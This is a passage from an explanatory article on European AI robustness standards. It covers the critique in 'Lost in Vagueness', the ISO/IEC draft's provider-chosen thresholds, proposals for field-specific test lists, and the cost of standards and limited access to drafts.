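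*Lost in Vagueness* considers it hardly feasible for a standard to be both general and specific enough. It argues that, under the Commission's request, a standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The paper warns that general standards could leave providers so much room for interpretation that compliance becomes superficial.

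The ISO/IEC draft, which appeared shortly after the paper, partly addresses this criticism. It offers several methods, explains when they are useful and requires reasons for each threshold. But it covers only neural networks, and the provider still chooses both the changes and the limits. For example, if the detection rate of triage software falls by 30 points on a common type of scanner, the software fails if its provider has set a limit of five points, but passes if the provider has set a limit of 35 and given a plausible-sounding explanation. The duty to justify the limit therefore helps only if an assessor is willing and able to reject a bad explanation.

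As a remedy, *Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards that set common principles and terms, along with standards for each field that list the changes that matter there and where in development they arise. Standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions. The repository would be easier to update than a standard, but it would be informative only. The standards bodies would have to examine proposals carefully, since providers have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass.

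There are good arguments for starting with general standards. A speech recogniser might serve an emergency call centre, a recruiter and a court, and its provider would not want to follow three conflicting procedures. Standards also take a long time to write, and if the robustness standard is already likely to be late, adding separate ones for all eight areas in Annex III would cause further delay or leave some areas without one. Some high-risk products would fit none of the drafters' categories.

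Specific lists of conditions to test would still be more useful than specific pass marks. Experts could agree fairly easily that medical imaging software needs tests with different scanners, patient groups and rates of disease. Such a list would prevent a company from leaving out the scanner on which its product fails. Agreeing on one acceptable detection rate would be much harder, because hospitals use the software in different ways. A general procedure with a short mandatory list for each field would address the strongest part of the criticism without requiring a complete standard for every product.

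The current programme contains some specialised work, but it is organised by technology and concentrates on accuracy. Portail Qualité lists a European project on evaluating computer vision systems and an international one on language processing, neither of which mentions robustness in its title.

### Who can read the standards

Providers, researchers and patients who want to check what a standard requires often have to pay. In 2026 the German price for the draft on human oversight started at €105.20, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a starting price of €76.70 for the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3. These sums are small for a medical device manufacturer but a greater obstacle for a student or charity that needs several standards, especially as the final versions may cost extra.

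Access before publication is also limited. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the trade union confederation, says that ongoing projects are confidential and refers outsiders to their national standards body. Some drafts become public during consultation, as the full ISO/IEC text did on the website of Greece's standards body. In its request, the Commission asks for measures to help small companies and civil society take part, but these groups still need time and expertise to read and comment on long drafts.

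The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint from someone who had questioned the Commission about transparency in CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee. The range of experts affects the content of robustness standards as well as the fairness of the process. A committee with few doctors might overlook how a missed X-ray finding harms a patient, and one with few security researchers might accept robustness tests that use too weak an attack.

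Restricted access also affects the research that later standards depend on. *Lost in Vagueness* observes that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because the official ones are under copyright and not freely available. A laboratory may therefore develop a careful test for a different property from the one the standard requires, and a provider relying on its results will have to explain the difference.
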